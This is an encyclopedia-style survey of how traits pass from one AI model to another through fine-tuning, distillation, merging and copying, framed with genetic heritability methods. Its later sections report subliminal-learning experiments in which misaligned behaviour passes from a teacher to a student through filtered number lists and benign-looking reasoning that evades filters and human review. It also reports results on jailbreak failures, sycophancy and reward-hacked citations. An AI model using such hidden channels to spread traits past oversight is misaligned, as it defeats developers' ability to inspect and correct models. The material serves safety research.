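# Heritable properties of AI models across fine-tuning, distillation and copying

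## How one AI model descends from another

Heritable properties of AI models are behavioural tendencies that pass from one model to the next when developers build the new model from the old one. Most language models begin as an existing model that somebody trains further, and many also learn from text that another model wrote. A line of models made in this way is called a lineage, and a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as how often it refuses a certain kind of request, is called a behavioural trait. Researchers who study such traits have borrowed much of their vocabulary from biology, including "parent", "sibling" and "inheritance". They also face the old biological problem of distinguishing inherited traits from traits that relatives share for other reasons.

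Model families can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) catalogues 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them. In one of its family trees, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded descendants across five generations, many of them made by outside developers. Eighteen were made directly from Granite 3.1, five by further training and thirteen by compression. Only two of the eighteen have descendants of their own, and both are further-trained models.

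### What training changes

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program for combining them. The program takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could follow. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, the loss at each position in the text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each training step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss.

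Training from scratch begins with random weights. A random seed, the number used to start the computer's random-number generator, determines those weights and the order of the training examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. The first phase, pretraining, runs over trillions of tokens and usually produces a base model, whose weights are the starting point for further training. A base model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a descendant of that base model, gave only the name and his dates in office.

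Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller or more specific set of data or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the next-token loss used in pretraining but trains the model on example conversations. In preference tuning, the data are pairs of answers, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely.

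*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole lineage of this sort from the Allen Institute for AI, with every checkpoint public. The Think model began as a base model and went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. A trait can fall at one step of a lineage and rise at the next. On a test of following precise instructions, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 83.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 80.6 after preference tuning, 89.0 after reinforcement learning and 93.8 after a longer run of reinforcement learning.

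Training stages interact, so the change measured after each stage in such a series does not depend on that stage alone. Ettinger and colleagues got larger gains from reinforcement learning when it came after preference tuning than when it followed supervised fine-tuning directly. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how the final model would behave if the updates from one stage had never happened. They estimate the answer without retraining the model, and they tested the method on image classification and toxic text detection.

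A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's conversation, such as an instruction to be brief or to play a character. It can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A descendant does not inherit this effect unless somebody copies the prompt or trains the descendant on answers produced with it. Anyone comparing a parent model with its child therefore has to give both the same prompt.

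### Routes of descent

A model made by **further training** starts with all of its parent's weights, which the training then changes. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree in which the root is a pretrained model and every other model started from the weights of exactly one parent. The parent and child often come from different organisations. The checkpoints in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) include Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and Zephyr, which a Hugging Face team built on Mistral 7B.

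Training all of a model's weights is expensive, so many developers train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, instead. They freeze the original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536 to train, or 0.4 per cent as many. In the usual procedure, as described in *BaLoRA* (2026), B starts at zero, so the child initially matches its parent exactly, and after training the developer can merge BA into the original weights. Before this merge, the parent's weights remain unchanged within the child, and removing the adapter restores the parent.

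**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, without transferring any weights. In the most common form, which transfers only text, the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student goes through supervised fine-tuning on the answers. Another form also uses the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *k* the probability *q*(*k*) and the student gives it *p*(*k*), the loss at that position is −Σ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*), summed over the whole vocabulary. The student therefore learns from other tokens to which the teacher gave high probability, as well as from the one it chose. This often requires both models to use the same tokenizer. In on-policy distillation, which Lambert describes as now a core method, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade each token. Several teachers can grade at once, as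 they did for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A student therefore has ancestors whose weights it did not inherit. For example, Olmo 3 Think's weights come from the Allen Institute's own base model, but much of the text for its supervised fine-tuning came from DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For preference tuning, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen 3 series wrote the better answers and a very small one wrote the worse answers. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the supervised fine-tuning text to remove examples that mentioned other developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, a precaution that makes sense only if a student can pick up such things from text.

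Some of a teacher model's writing habits pass to its student through distillation and persist through later training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek R1 and twelve public models that various groups later made from those two. They reduced each answer to its sequences of three to five parts of speech, which removes most of the content but keeps the sentence structure, and compared the result with the profiles of several candidate teachers. All twelve descendants were closest to R1 on both mathematical and conversational prompts, while the two original Qwen models, which had not been distilled from R1, were not. Ten of the twelve had since gone through reward-based or self-play training with no new text from R1. The method can only choose among the listed candidates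 and may not be able to distinguish two releases of the same teacher, but the difference between the descendants and the original Qwen models is hard to explain except by distillation.

A single step can also combine the two routes. Meta made its small Llama 3.2 models by cutting parts out of a Llama 3.1 model and then training what remained by distillation, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes.

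**Copying** passes on all the weights, so two exact copies behave differently only because of differences in the prompt, the random choice of tokens or the hardware. A quantised copy stores each weight at lower precision, for example as one of 256 levels, to save memory. This changes nearly every weight slightly. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a method for identifying which of two related models is the parent from their weights alone. After 8-bit rounding of every model in three families, the method still correctly identified the parent in all 37 parent–child pairs.

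If a developer repeats a model's whole training recipe with a new random seed, the second model does not descend from the first. The two share data and a training method, but the second took no weights from the first.

**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models. The parents are usually fine-tunes of one base. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) combined up to twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models. A merged model has more than one parent, so it does not fit into a family tree that gives each model a single parent. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of family resemblance partly for this reason. They also found merges to be much rarer than the other routes. A merged model can outperform both its parents. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo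 3 base, the team ran one training stage twice with different seeds. The resulting models scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics tests, and their merger scored 69.7.

### Traits as directions inside a model

While a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These change with every text, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training. Many traits correspond to a direction in the space of activations. To find one, researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that do not, average the activations over each group, and subtract: *v* = mean(with trait) − mean(without). Projecting new activations onto *v* estimates how strongly the trait is present. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of *v* while the model is writing, replacing the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*. The projection alone shows only a correlation,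 but if adding *v* produces the behaviour, the direction has some causal effect on it.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this to the helpful character that chat models present by default. They had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer a common set of 240 questions. To find the axis, they subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant. When told to act as a debugger, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B still gave its name as Qwen. After the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The approach is not confined to roles. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's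 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the experiment more relevant to descent, Lu and colleagues took the direction from two fine-tuned models and added it to the base models they came from. When the base models then completed the opening "My job is to", they described more helpers, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction already had an effect in the base models, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly took over an existing character and later attached other things to it, such as being an AI. The result also shows why it helps to distinguish a trait that a model carries internally from its expression in behaviour, since a base model may carry the makings of an assistant but rarely act like one.

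### Inherited, heritable, constant, functional

People often run together four claims about a trait, and none of them implies the next.

A trait is *inherited* if a descendant has it because the ancestor had it. For example, the twelve later models share DeepSeek R1's sentence patterns. The original Qwen models lack these patterns, which is evidence that the later models got them from R1.

A trait is *heritable* to the extent that differences in it go with differences in ancestry within a stated group of models, called the comparison set. Heritability is measured as the share of the trait's variance that ancestry accounts for. A trait can therefore be inherited without being heritable. All twelve descendants of R1 have the teacher's pattern, for example, so its presence does not vary and there is no difference for ancestry to explain. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) gives an example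 of differences that do follow descent. It compares the "fingerprints" of images from 18 image generators, five of them merges, with the generators' known family tree. Across the 153 possible pairs, the distance between fingerprints and the distance on the tree had a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so ancestry matters there but other factors clearly do too.

A trait is *constant* if every model in the comparison set has it. A constant trait cannot be heritable within that set, because it has no variation for descent to explain. The main axis that Lu and colleagues found, running from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, is nearly constant across their three models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tested whether shared lineage explains another widely shared trait, an internal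 arrangement common to many small models. The preregistered prediction was that it does, but the prediction failed because two models trained from scratch without any teacher ranked fifth and seventh of fourteen for the arrangement, ahead of both distilled Llama models.

A trait is *functional* if it does something that helps explain why it is there or, on other theories of function, something that contributes to what the whole system can do. Long answers full of headings and lists may be functional. Lambert compares a Tülu 3 model's answers before and after preference tuning. The two contain similar information, but the second is much longer and more structured, and Lambert notes that length correlates with what human raters prefer. If training favoured the format because raters liked it, the format has at least the kind of history that the first theory requires. A trait can also be consistent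 without being functional. When Ettinger and colleagues included the special markers that separate chat turns in a late stage of base-model training, the resulting models consistently put those markers into their own output. The markers served no purpose there, and they interfered so badly with the reading of the models' answers that the score on a school mathematics test fell from 49.43 to 0, and the team removed them from the data.

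## What heritability means and how to measure it in models

Geneticists developed the practice of measuring heritability as a share of variance for traits that vary by degree, such as human height or the number of leaves on a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry describes a heritable trait as one in which offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population.

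### Heritability in quantitative genetics

The variance of a trait is the average squared distance between each individual's value and the population mean. Geneticists call it the phenotypic variance, V(P), because the phenotype is the trait as it appears in the organism. In the simplest model it has two parts:

V(P) = V(G) + V(E)

V(G) is the variance due to genetic differences, and V(E) is the variance due to environmental differences. Broad-sense heritability is V(G) / V(P), which lies between 0 and 1. Narrow-sense heritability, written h², is V(A) / V(P), where V(A) is the part of V(G) due to gene effects that add up. Suppose plants with two copies of variant *a* are 1 unit tall and plants with two copies of variant *A* are 2 units tall. If the effects add up, plants with one copy of each are 1.5 units tall. If those plants are 2 units tall instead, *A* is dominant, and some of the genetic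 variance is not additive.

Breeders use h² to predict the result of selection. If the chosen parents average S above the population mean, their offspring should average R = h²S above it. With an h² of 0.4, parents 10 cm taller than average have offspring about 4 cm taller than average. The formula follows from the more general Price equation.

Researchers can estimate h² by parent-offspring regression. For height, they plot the average height of each couple's children against the average height of the couple and fit a straight line, whose slope is the estimate. In the encyclopedia's illustration, the slope is 0.75. The method works only under restrictive conditions. If tall parents also feed their children better, for example, the slope includes the effect of the food.

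Twin studies try to remove the effect of a shared home. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, but both usually grow up together. Falconer's formula therefore estimates heritability, h², by doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins: h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal). If identical twins correlate at 0.95 in height and fraternal twins at 0.55, h² is 0.8. Falconer himself thought the formula inadequate because it ignores non-additive genetic effects.

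### A ratio for a population

An h² of 0.8 for height does not mean that genes supplied 80 per cent of any person's height. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974) explains why with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no measurement can divide the wall between them. Genes and environment work together in the second way, so it makes no sense to attribute some inches of a person's height to genes and the rest to environment.

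The analysis of variance instead measures how far individuals differ from the population mean and what those differences are associated with. Lewontin called the result "a local analysis" because it depends on the genotypes and environments in the population studied. A small genetic variance may mean that the genes in question barely affect the trait, or that everyone has the same versions of them. A high heritability also doesn't make a trait hard to change. Lewontin pointed out that a trait with a heritability of 1.0 could still change completely after a simple change in the environment, and that if this were not so, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

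Lewontin also objected to the simple two-part equation. A fuller version adds a term for interaction, where the effect of an environment differs between genotypes, and a term for covariance, where certain genotypes tend to end up in certain environments. For instance, a plant whose genes make it large may also grow longer roots and reach richer soil. Lewontin argued that these terms are rarely negligible and that biologists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the trait for each genotype in each environment. In his graph of fruit fly larvae's survival at three temperatures, many of the genotypes' lines cross, so which genotype does better depends on the temperature. A study confined to cool places could still find a strong genetic effect and almost no interaction. Holding the environment constant can even raise the total variance, if researchers fix it at a temperature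 where the genotypes differ most.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology share Lewontin's doubts about heritability analysis, while Sesardic has strongly defended it and others have defended it more cautiously. Much of the dispute is about whether the interaction and covariance terms are small. This is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer for people because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments.

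### Ancestry, environment and noise in a model

The encyclopedia describes a thought experiment in which someone clones a tall student and a short one and swaps the clones' environments. Researchers can easily do the equivalent with models by copying the weights of two base models and training each copy on the other model's data.

In the most direct translation from genetics, a behavioural trait corresponds to the phenotype, the base model to the genotype, the fine-tuning data and method to the environment, and the random seed to accidents of development. The prompt is also part of the environment, but only during the test. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) found that how consistently models show behavioural traits varies with model size, fine-tuning and prompting. Broad-sense heritability is a closer counterpart than narrow-sense heritability, because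 a base model passes on all its weights without mixing them with another parent's, as a plant passes on all its genes through a cutting.

A heritability estimate depends on what counts as the ancestor. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 25 recipes for pretraining data, with three base models for each recipe that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave every base the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models, and measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests. The data recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in this rate, the base within its recipe for 32 per cent, and the safety-training seed for 19 per cent. If the ancestor is the base model, ancestry accounts for 81 per cent, since the recipe and the pretraining run both act through the base's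 weights. Counting only what a pretraining run passes on beyond the effect of its data gives 32 per cent. Both figures would probably be lower if the models had also differed in their safety data.

The twin method carries over to models, except that there is no reason to double the difference between the correlations. Two models either share a base or do not, so there is no equivalent of fraternal twins, who share half their genes. *Heritability* (2026), a statistical paper, gives a similar explanation for the factor of two. It defines heritability through counterfactuals, which also covers traits whose causes do not combine additively. In the simple additive model, the one-generation version of its definition is exactly half the twin estimate. Researchers can carry out such counterfactuals on models by training a different base on the same data.

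### A worked example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two base models, A and B, on two datasets, X and Y, and measures how often the resulting models agree with a user's factual error.

| | Data X | Data Y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Base B | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Mean | 50% | 60% | 55% |

Each base's mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 55, so the base contributes a variance of 10² = 100. Each dataset's mean is 5 points from the overall mean, so the data contribute 5² = 25. Adding these two effects to the overall mean reproduces all four rates exactly (AX, for example, is 55 − 10 − 5 = 40), so there is no interaction.

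Now suppose the developer trains each combination twice, and one seed gives a rate 5 points above the figure in the table and the other 5 points below. This adds another 25 to the variance, bringing the total over the eight models to 150. The base accounts for 100 of that, or two thirds.

That share changes with the comparison set, even though A and B stay the same. In the table below, base C gives 50 per cent on X and 60 per cent on Y, and dataset Z gives 70 per cent with A and 90 per cent with B. The seeds add 25 in every row.

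| Comparison set | Variance from base | Variance from data | Base's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B on X and Y | 100 | 25 | 67% |
| A and C on X and Y | 25 | 25 | 33% |
| A and B on X only | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| A and B on X and Z | 100 | 225 | 29% |
| A and B on X and Y, nine models from A for each one from B | 36 | 25 | 42% |

In the last row, every model behaves as before and only the proportions have changed. If all the models came from A, the base's share would be zero, however strongly A's weights affected the behaviour.

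Real experiments show the same dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of cities, varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned the models on a new geometric task and tested them on combinations of cities left out of the fine-tuning. For seven pretraining runs chosen to span the range from best to worst, the pretraining run accounted for 89.9 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. For 43 runs picked at random, the pretraining run accounted for 73.6 per cent. The second figure better represents a typical set of runs, because choosing extreme cases exaggerates the differences between runs.

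An interaction can hide an effect completely. Suppose base B had given 70 per cent on X and 60 per cent on Y, the reverse of its rates in the example. Both datasets would then have a mean of 55 per cent, so the data would contribute no variance on their own. The base would still account for two thirds of the total variance, and the 25 previously due to the data would appear as interaction. Someone who looked only at the separate effects of base and data would conclude that the choice of data made no difference, although it moves every model by 10 points. The effect is visible in the four rates, which are the norm of reaction for these two bases.

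The slope of a parent-offspring regression measures how much of the difference between the parents remains after training, while the variance share measures how far the differences among the descendants depend on which parent they came from. Suppose that before fine-tuning, A agreed with the user's error 30 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, and that their descendants average 45 and 65 per cent. The gap of 20 points is unchanged, so the slope is 1. If A had started at 10 per cent and B at 90, the gap would have shrunk from 80 points to 20, and the slope would be 0.25. The base's share of the variance among the descendants is two thirds in both cases. In genetics the two measures can agree because parents and offspring vary by similar amounts in similar conditions. A base model and its fine-tuned descendants usually do not, so a study of models should report both.

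### Interactions and several parents

There is good evidence that base models and training interact. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied eighteen further-training runs on two small base models, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Independent runs from the same base largely agreed on which rarely solved problems improved, with an estimated ceiling on agreement of about 0.9. The correlation between the two bases was only 0.25. The effect of training on a given problem therefore depended heavily on the base, and an average over both bases would describe neither well.

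A second difficulty is that a model can have several parents that contribute in different ways. In animals, each parent supplies about half of the genes, and the standard formulas rely on this. A merged model may take any proportion from each parent, and in distillation the teacher's text counts as both environment and inheritance for the student.

In the worked example, suppose that a teacher that often agrees with its users wrote the answers in dataset Y, and a more critical teacher wrote those in dataset X. The data's 25 units of variance would then reflect differences between the teachers. Descent through weights would still account for 100 of the 150 units, but descent through weights and data combined would account for 125, or five sixths. To support the second figure, the experimenter would have to give both teachers the same questions, because different topics could otherwise produce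 the same result.

We can predict a model's performance without separating these routes. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) describes a method that predicts a model's benchmark results partly from those of its recorded parents, including the several parents of a merged model. Across 2,934 public models, adding these family links consistently improved the predictions. This is probably the closest large-scale counterpart to parent-offspring regression, but it does not show why relatives have similar scores.

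A variance share does not explain the behaviour of a single model. Zhang and colleagues' method does address a single model, by estimating how it would behave without one of its training stages. However, when stages interact, the effects of removing each one need not add up to their combined effect.

### The crossed design

The best way to separate these factors is to fine-tune every base model on every dataset, repeat each combination with several seeds, include models that are unrelated to one another, and test all of them on several sets of prompts. Four bases, four datasets and three seeds would take 48 training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a small version of this design, with two bases, two datasets and three seeds.

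**Without crossing**, the effects of the base and the data are confounded. If the developer in the worked example had trained only AX and BY, the rates would be 40 and 70 per cent. The base accounts for 20 of those 30 points, but the same two rates could arise if it accounted for all of them or none. Released models often have this problem, because companies mostly tune their own bases on their own data. This is the covariance term in Lewontin's equation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) encounters it when testing whether later training makes models invent more references. The companies behind closed models offer no base version, so the study compares training stages within three open series that have checkpoints from the base onwards. But the two Llama series share one training recipe and the OLMo series has another, so a difference between the two families could come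 from either the base or the recipe.

Partial crossing saves money by testing only some combinations of design choices, but it cannot fully separate their effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes an experiment with five on/off design choices that covers 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds each. The selection is balanced, but the measured effect of each choice is mixed with the joint effect of the other four, and the joint effect of each pair is mixed with that of the remaining three. The results are reliable only if the joint effects of three or four choices are small.

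**Without several seeds**, chance differences between runs can be mistaken for inherited ones. In the worked example, one choice of seeds would give 45 per cent for AX and 55 for BX, which halves the apparent gap between the bases. Another would give 35 and 65, which widens it. Noise of this size is realistic. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 in accuracy over five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. A single run per combination also makes it impossible to distinguish interaction from noise. Yang and Park crossed the initial weights of ten pretraining runs with the data orders of the same ten runs, and found that neither component predicted how well a new combination would do. They took this as evidence of interaction, but each combination had only one run, so chance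 differences between runs could explain part of the result.

The claim also determines which training stage the researcher needs to repeat with different random seeds. Repeating only the fine-tuning is enough to show that a trait came from one particular base model. To show that it came from that model's pretraining data, the researcher needs several base models pretrained on the same data with different seeds.

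Without unrelated models as controls, a study can mistake what all models have in common for inheritance. Chang and colleagues also compared which requests each model failed to refuse. Two models from the same base had patterns that correlated at 0.984, but models from different pretraining runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and models that shared neither the run nor the data recipe still correlated at 0.779. Sharing a base therefore added only 0.173 to the correlation between models trained on the same data, much less than the 0.984 alone would suggest. The controls must be unrelated, because two bases that learned from the same teacher would make the effect of ancestry look smaller than it is. A shared environment causes the opposite error, making the effect look larger. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, which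 simple genetic transmission with random mutation would not produce.

Experimenters need several prompts to tell a general trait from a reaction to one particular wording. This applies to the worked example because agreement with users takes several forms. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows this tendency from base models to finished ones, found that most models accepted the user's framing of a problem at a high and fairly stable rate throughout training, while their tendency to offer validation changed much more. The language of the prompts also matters. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after harmless training in Portuguese, a small Gemma model complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese as before, and that results differed between base models and test languages. An experimenter who tested only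 in English could miss most of such a change.

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, can include prompts in the calculation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade language learners' answers. It estimates separate variances for prompts, models, their combinations and repeated runs, then predicts how dependable an average over more of each would be. The interaction between models and prompts is the important component for a study of inheritance, since it measures how much changing the prompt reorders the models. *DEPART* (2026) reports the size of a related interaction, between models and the language of the test, in multilingual benchmarks. On language-understanding tasks, model identity accounted for 66.7 per cent of the variance, and particular pairings of model and language accounted for another 7 to 9 per cent.

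The same theory distinguishes fixed factors from random ones. Bases A and B are fixed if they are the only ones of interest, and the two-thirds share then applies only to them. If they are treated as a random sample of bases in general, the estimate of how much bases vary depends on a single difference, the one between A and B. Even large experiments give imprecise estimates of this kind of variation. With 25 data recipes and 150 models, Chang and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for the recipe's share of the variance in refusal ran from 12 to 70 per cent.

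## Which traits pass from teacher to student in distillation experiments

In a distillation experiment, researchers train identical students on text from different teachers, so a consistent difference between the students must have come through the text. Often a reader can see the source of the difference in the text. The twelve descendants of DeepSeek R1 kept its sentence patterns, which were visible in the answers R1 wrote for their ancestors. Skills and a stated identity can pass in the same way. The Olmo 3 team trained on R1's reasoning to pass on its skills, and removed mentions of other developers to keep a stated identity from passing too.

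A student can pick up its teacher's attitude toward a subject from training data that doesn't mention the subject. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered open-ended questions under an instruction to fill its answers with love for Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. A filter then removed every explicit or implicit mention of the subject. Students built on Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Gemma 3 4B still came to prefer the subject after training on these answers. Since the students came from three model families, the preference probably passed through themes and tone that many models associate with the subject.

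A student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers. This is called subliminal learning, and most controlled evidence on distillation now concerns it.

### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, named the phenomenon and devised its standard experiment, which *Nature* published in April 2026. The main version works as follows:

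1. **Teacher.** The researchers take a model, GPT-4.1 nano, and give it a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. **Numbers.** They ask this teacher to continue short lists of three-digit numbers, and collect 30,000 answers.
3. **Filter.** They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. **Student.** They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, without the owl prompt.
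5. **Test.** They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The two controls are the original model with no further training and a student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt. The second control shows the effect of training on numbers alone.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained on numbers written by the teacher named its favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code.

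Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, gave harmful answers too, even though the filter had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. The student trained on it still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

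The filter might have missed signs of the trait, so the researchers read many examples by hand, asked other models to classify the data, and put the data into a model's prompt instead of training on it. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. Experiments with different base models gave better evidence that the filter had worked. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no such effect on a student built on Qwen2.5, and transfer between different GPT models mostly failed as well. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If the numbers contained a general hint of owls, any capable model should have been able to learn from it.

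The effect of the data depends on the base model, since the same numbers raise the preference for owls in one base model and leave it unchanged in another.

### The shared-initialisation theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the starting weights matter. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

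Let θ₀ be the shared weights and *f*(θ, *x*) the model's outputs for input *x*. The teacher takes one small step that lowers its own training loss *L*, for example a loss on sentences about loving owls:

θ_T = θ₀ + εΔ_T, where Δ_T = −∇*L*(θ₀)

Let *J*(*x*) be the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For small ε, the step changes the teacher's outputs by

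*f*(θ_T, *x*) − *f*(θ₀, *x*) ≈ ε*J*(*x*)Δ_T

The student starts at θ₀ and minimises half the squared distance to the teacher's outputs, averaged over some set of inputs, such as requests for numbers. Its first step follows the negative gradient of that loss:

Δ_S = E[*J*(*x*)ᵀ(*f*(θ_T, *x*) − *f*(θ₀, *x*))] ≈ εE[*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)]Δ_T

The inner product of the two steps is therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ εE[‖*J*(*x*)Δ_T‖²] ≥ 0

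An average of squared lengths cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Δ_T points in the direction in which *L*, the loss on the owl sentences, falls fastest, so the student's step also lowers *L*, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order, even though the student never sees those sentences.

Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its output on numbers is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. Training on owls raises the teacher's *a* to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. The student starts from the same weights and is trained only on the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises *a* and *b* equally until they add up to 0.1, so *a* ends at 0.05 and the student has half the teacher's liking for owls. The change in *b*, which did not happen in the teacher, may give the student a side effect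 that the teacher lacks. If the student had a different base, where the number output is *b* − *a*, training it on the same teacher output would lower *a* to −0.05 and make it like owls less.

The theorem is weaker than the experiment in several ways, and nobody could have predicted the 60 per cent figure from it alone. It allows the inner product to be zero, which happens if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs used for distillation. If the number output in the example depended on *b* alone, the student would learn nothing about owls. The theorem also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, whereas the owl student was trained only on tokens sampled from the teacher's probabilities and then filtered. Finally, the prompted teacher in the main experiment had exactly the student's weights, so there was no change in weights for the student to follow. The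 experiment also works with a teacher fine-tuned to love owls, which is closer to the theorem.

### After the first step

The proof covers only the first step of distillation, but real distillation takes hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the proof doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. At first, a teacher that has moved further from the shared starting point gives the student a clearer signal, but the student may then recover a smaller share of the change.

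Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the gradient alignment through a whole training run. They used a second experiment from Cloud and colleagues, in which a small network that classifies handwritten digits has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns the digits through the first ten outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The two sets of outputs affect each other only through the layers they share (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026).

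Students that had never seen a digit or a digit label classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55 per cent over 100 seeds, and individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. Chance is about 10 per cent. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's actual loss with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The inner product was positive on 78 per cent of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they removed the component shared with the digit-classification gradient from each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very slight alignment between the gradients, repeated over many steps, was therefore enough to teach most of these networks something about digits.

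A similar pattern appears in language models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each number sequence by its preference gap, which is how much more probable the sequence becomes when the model has the trait prompt instead of a neutral one:

*G* = log *P*(sequence | trait prompt) − average log *P*(sequence | neutral prompts)

The gap can be negative for a single sequence. But its average over sequences that the prompted teacher wrote is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This divergence is never negative, and it is positive whenever the prompt changes the distribution of the teacher's numbers at all, so in that case the data lean towards the trait on average.

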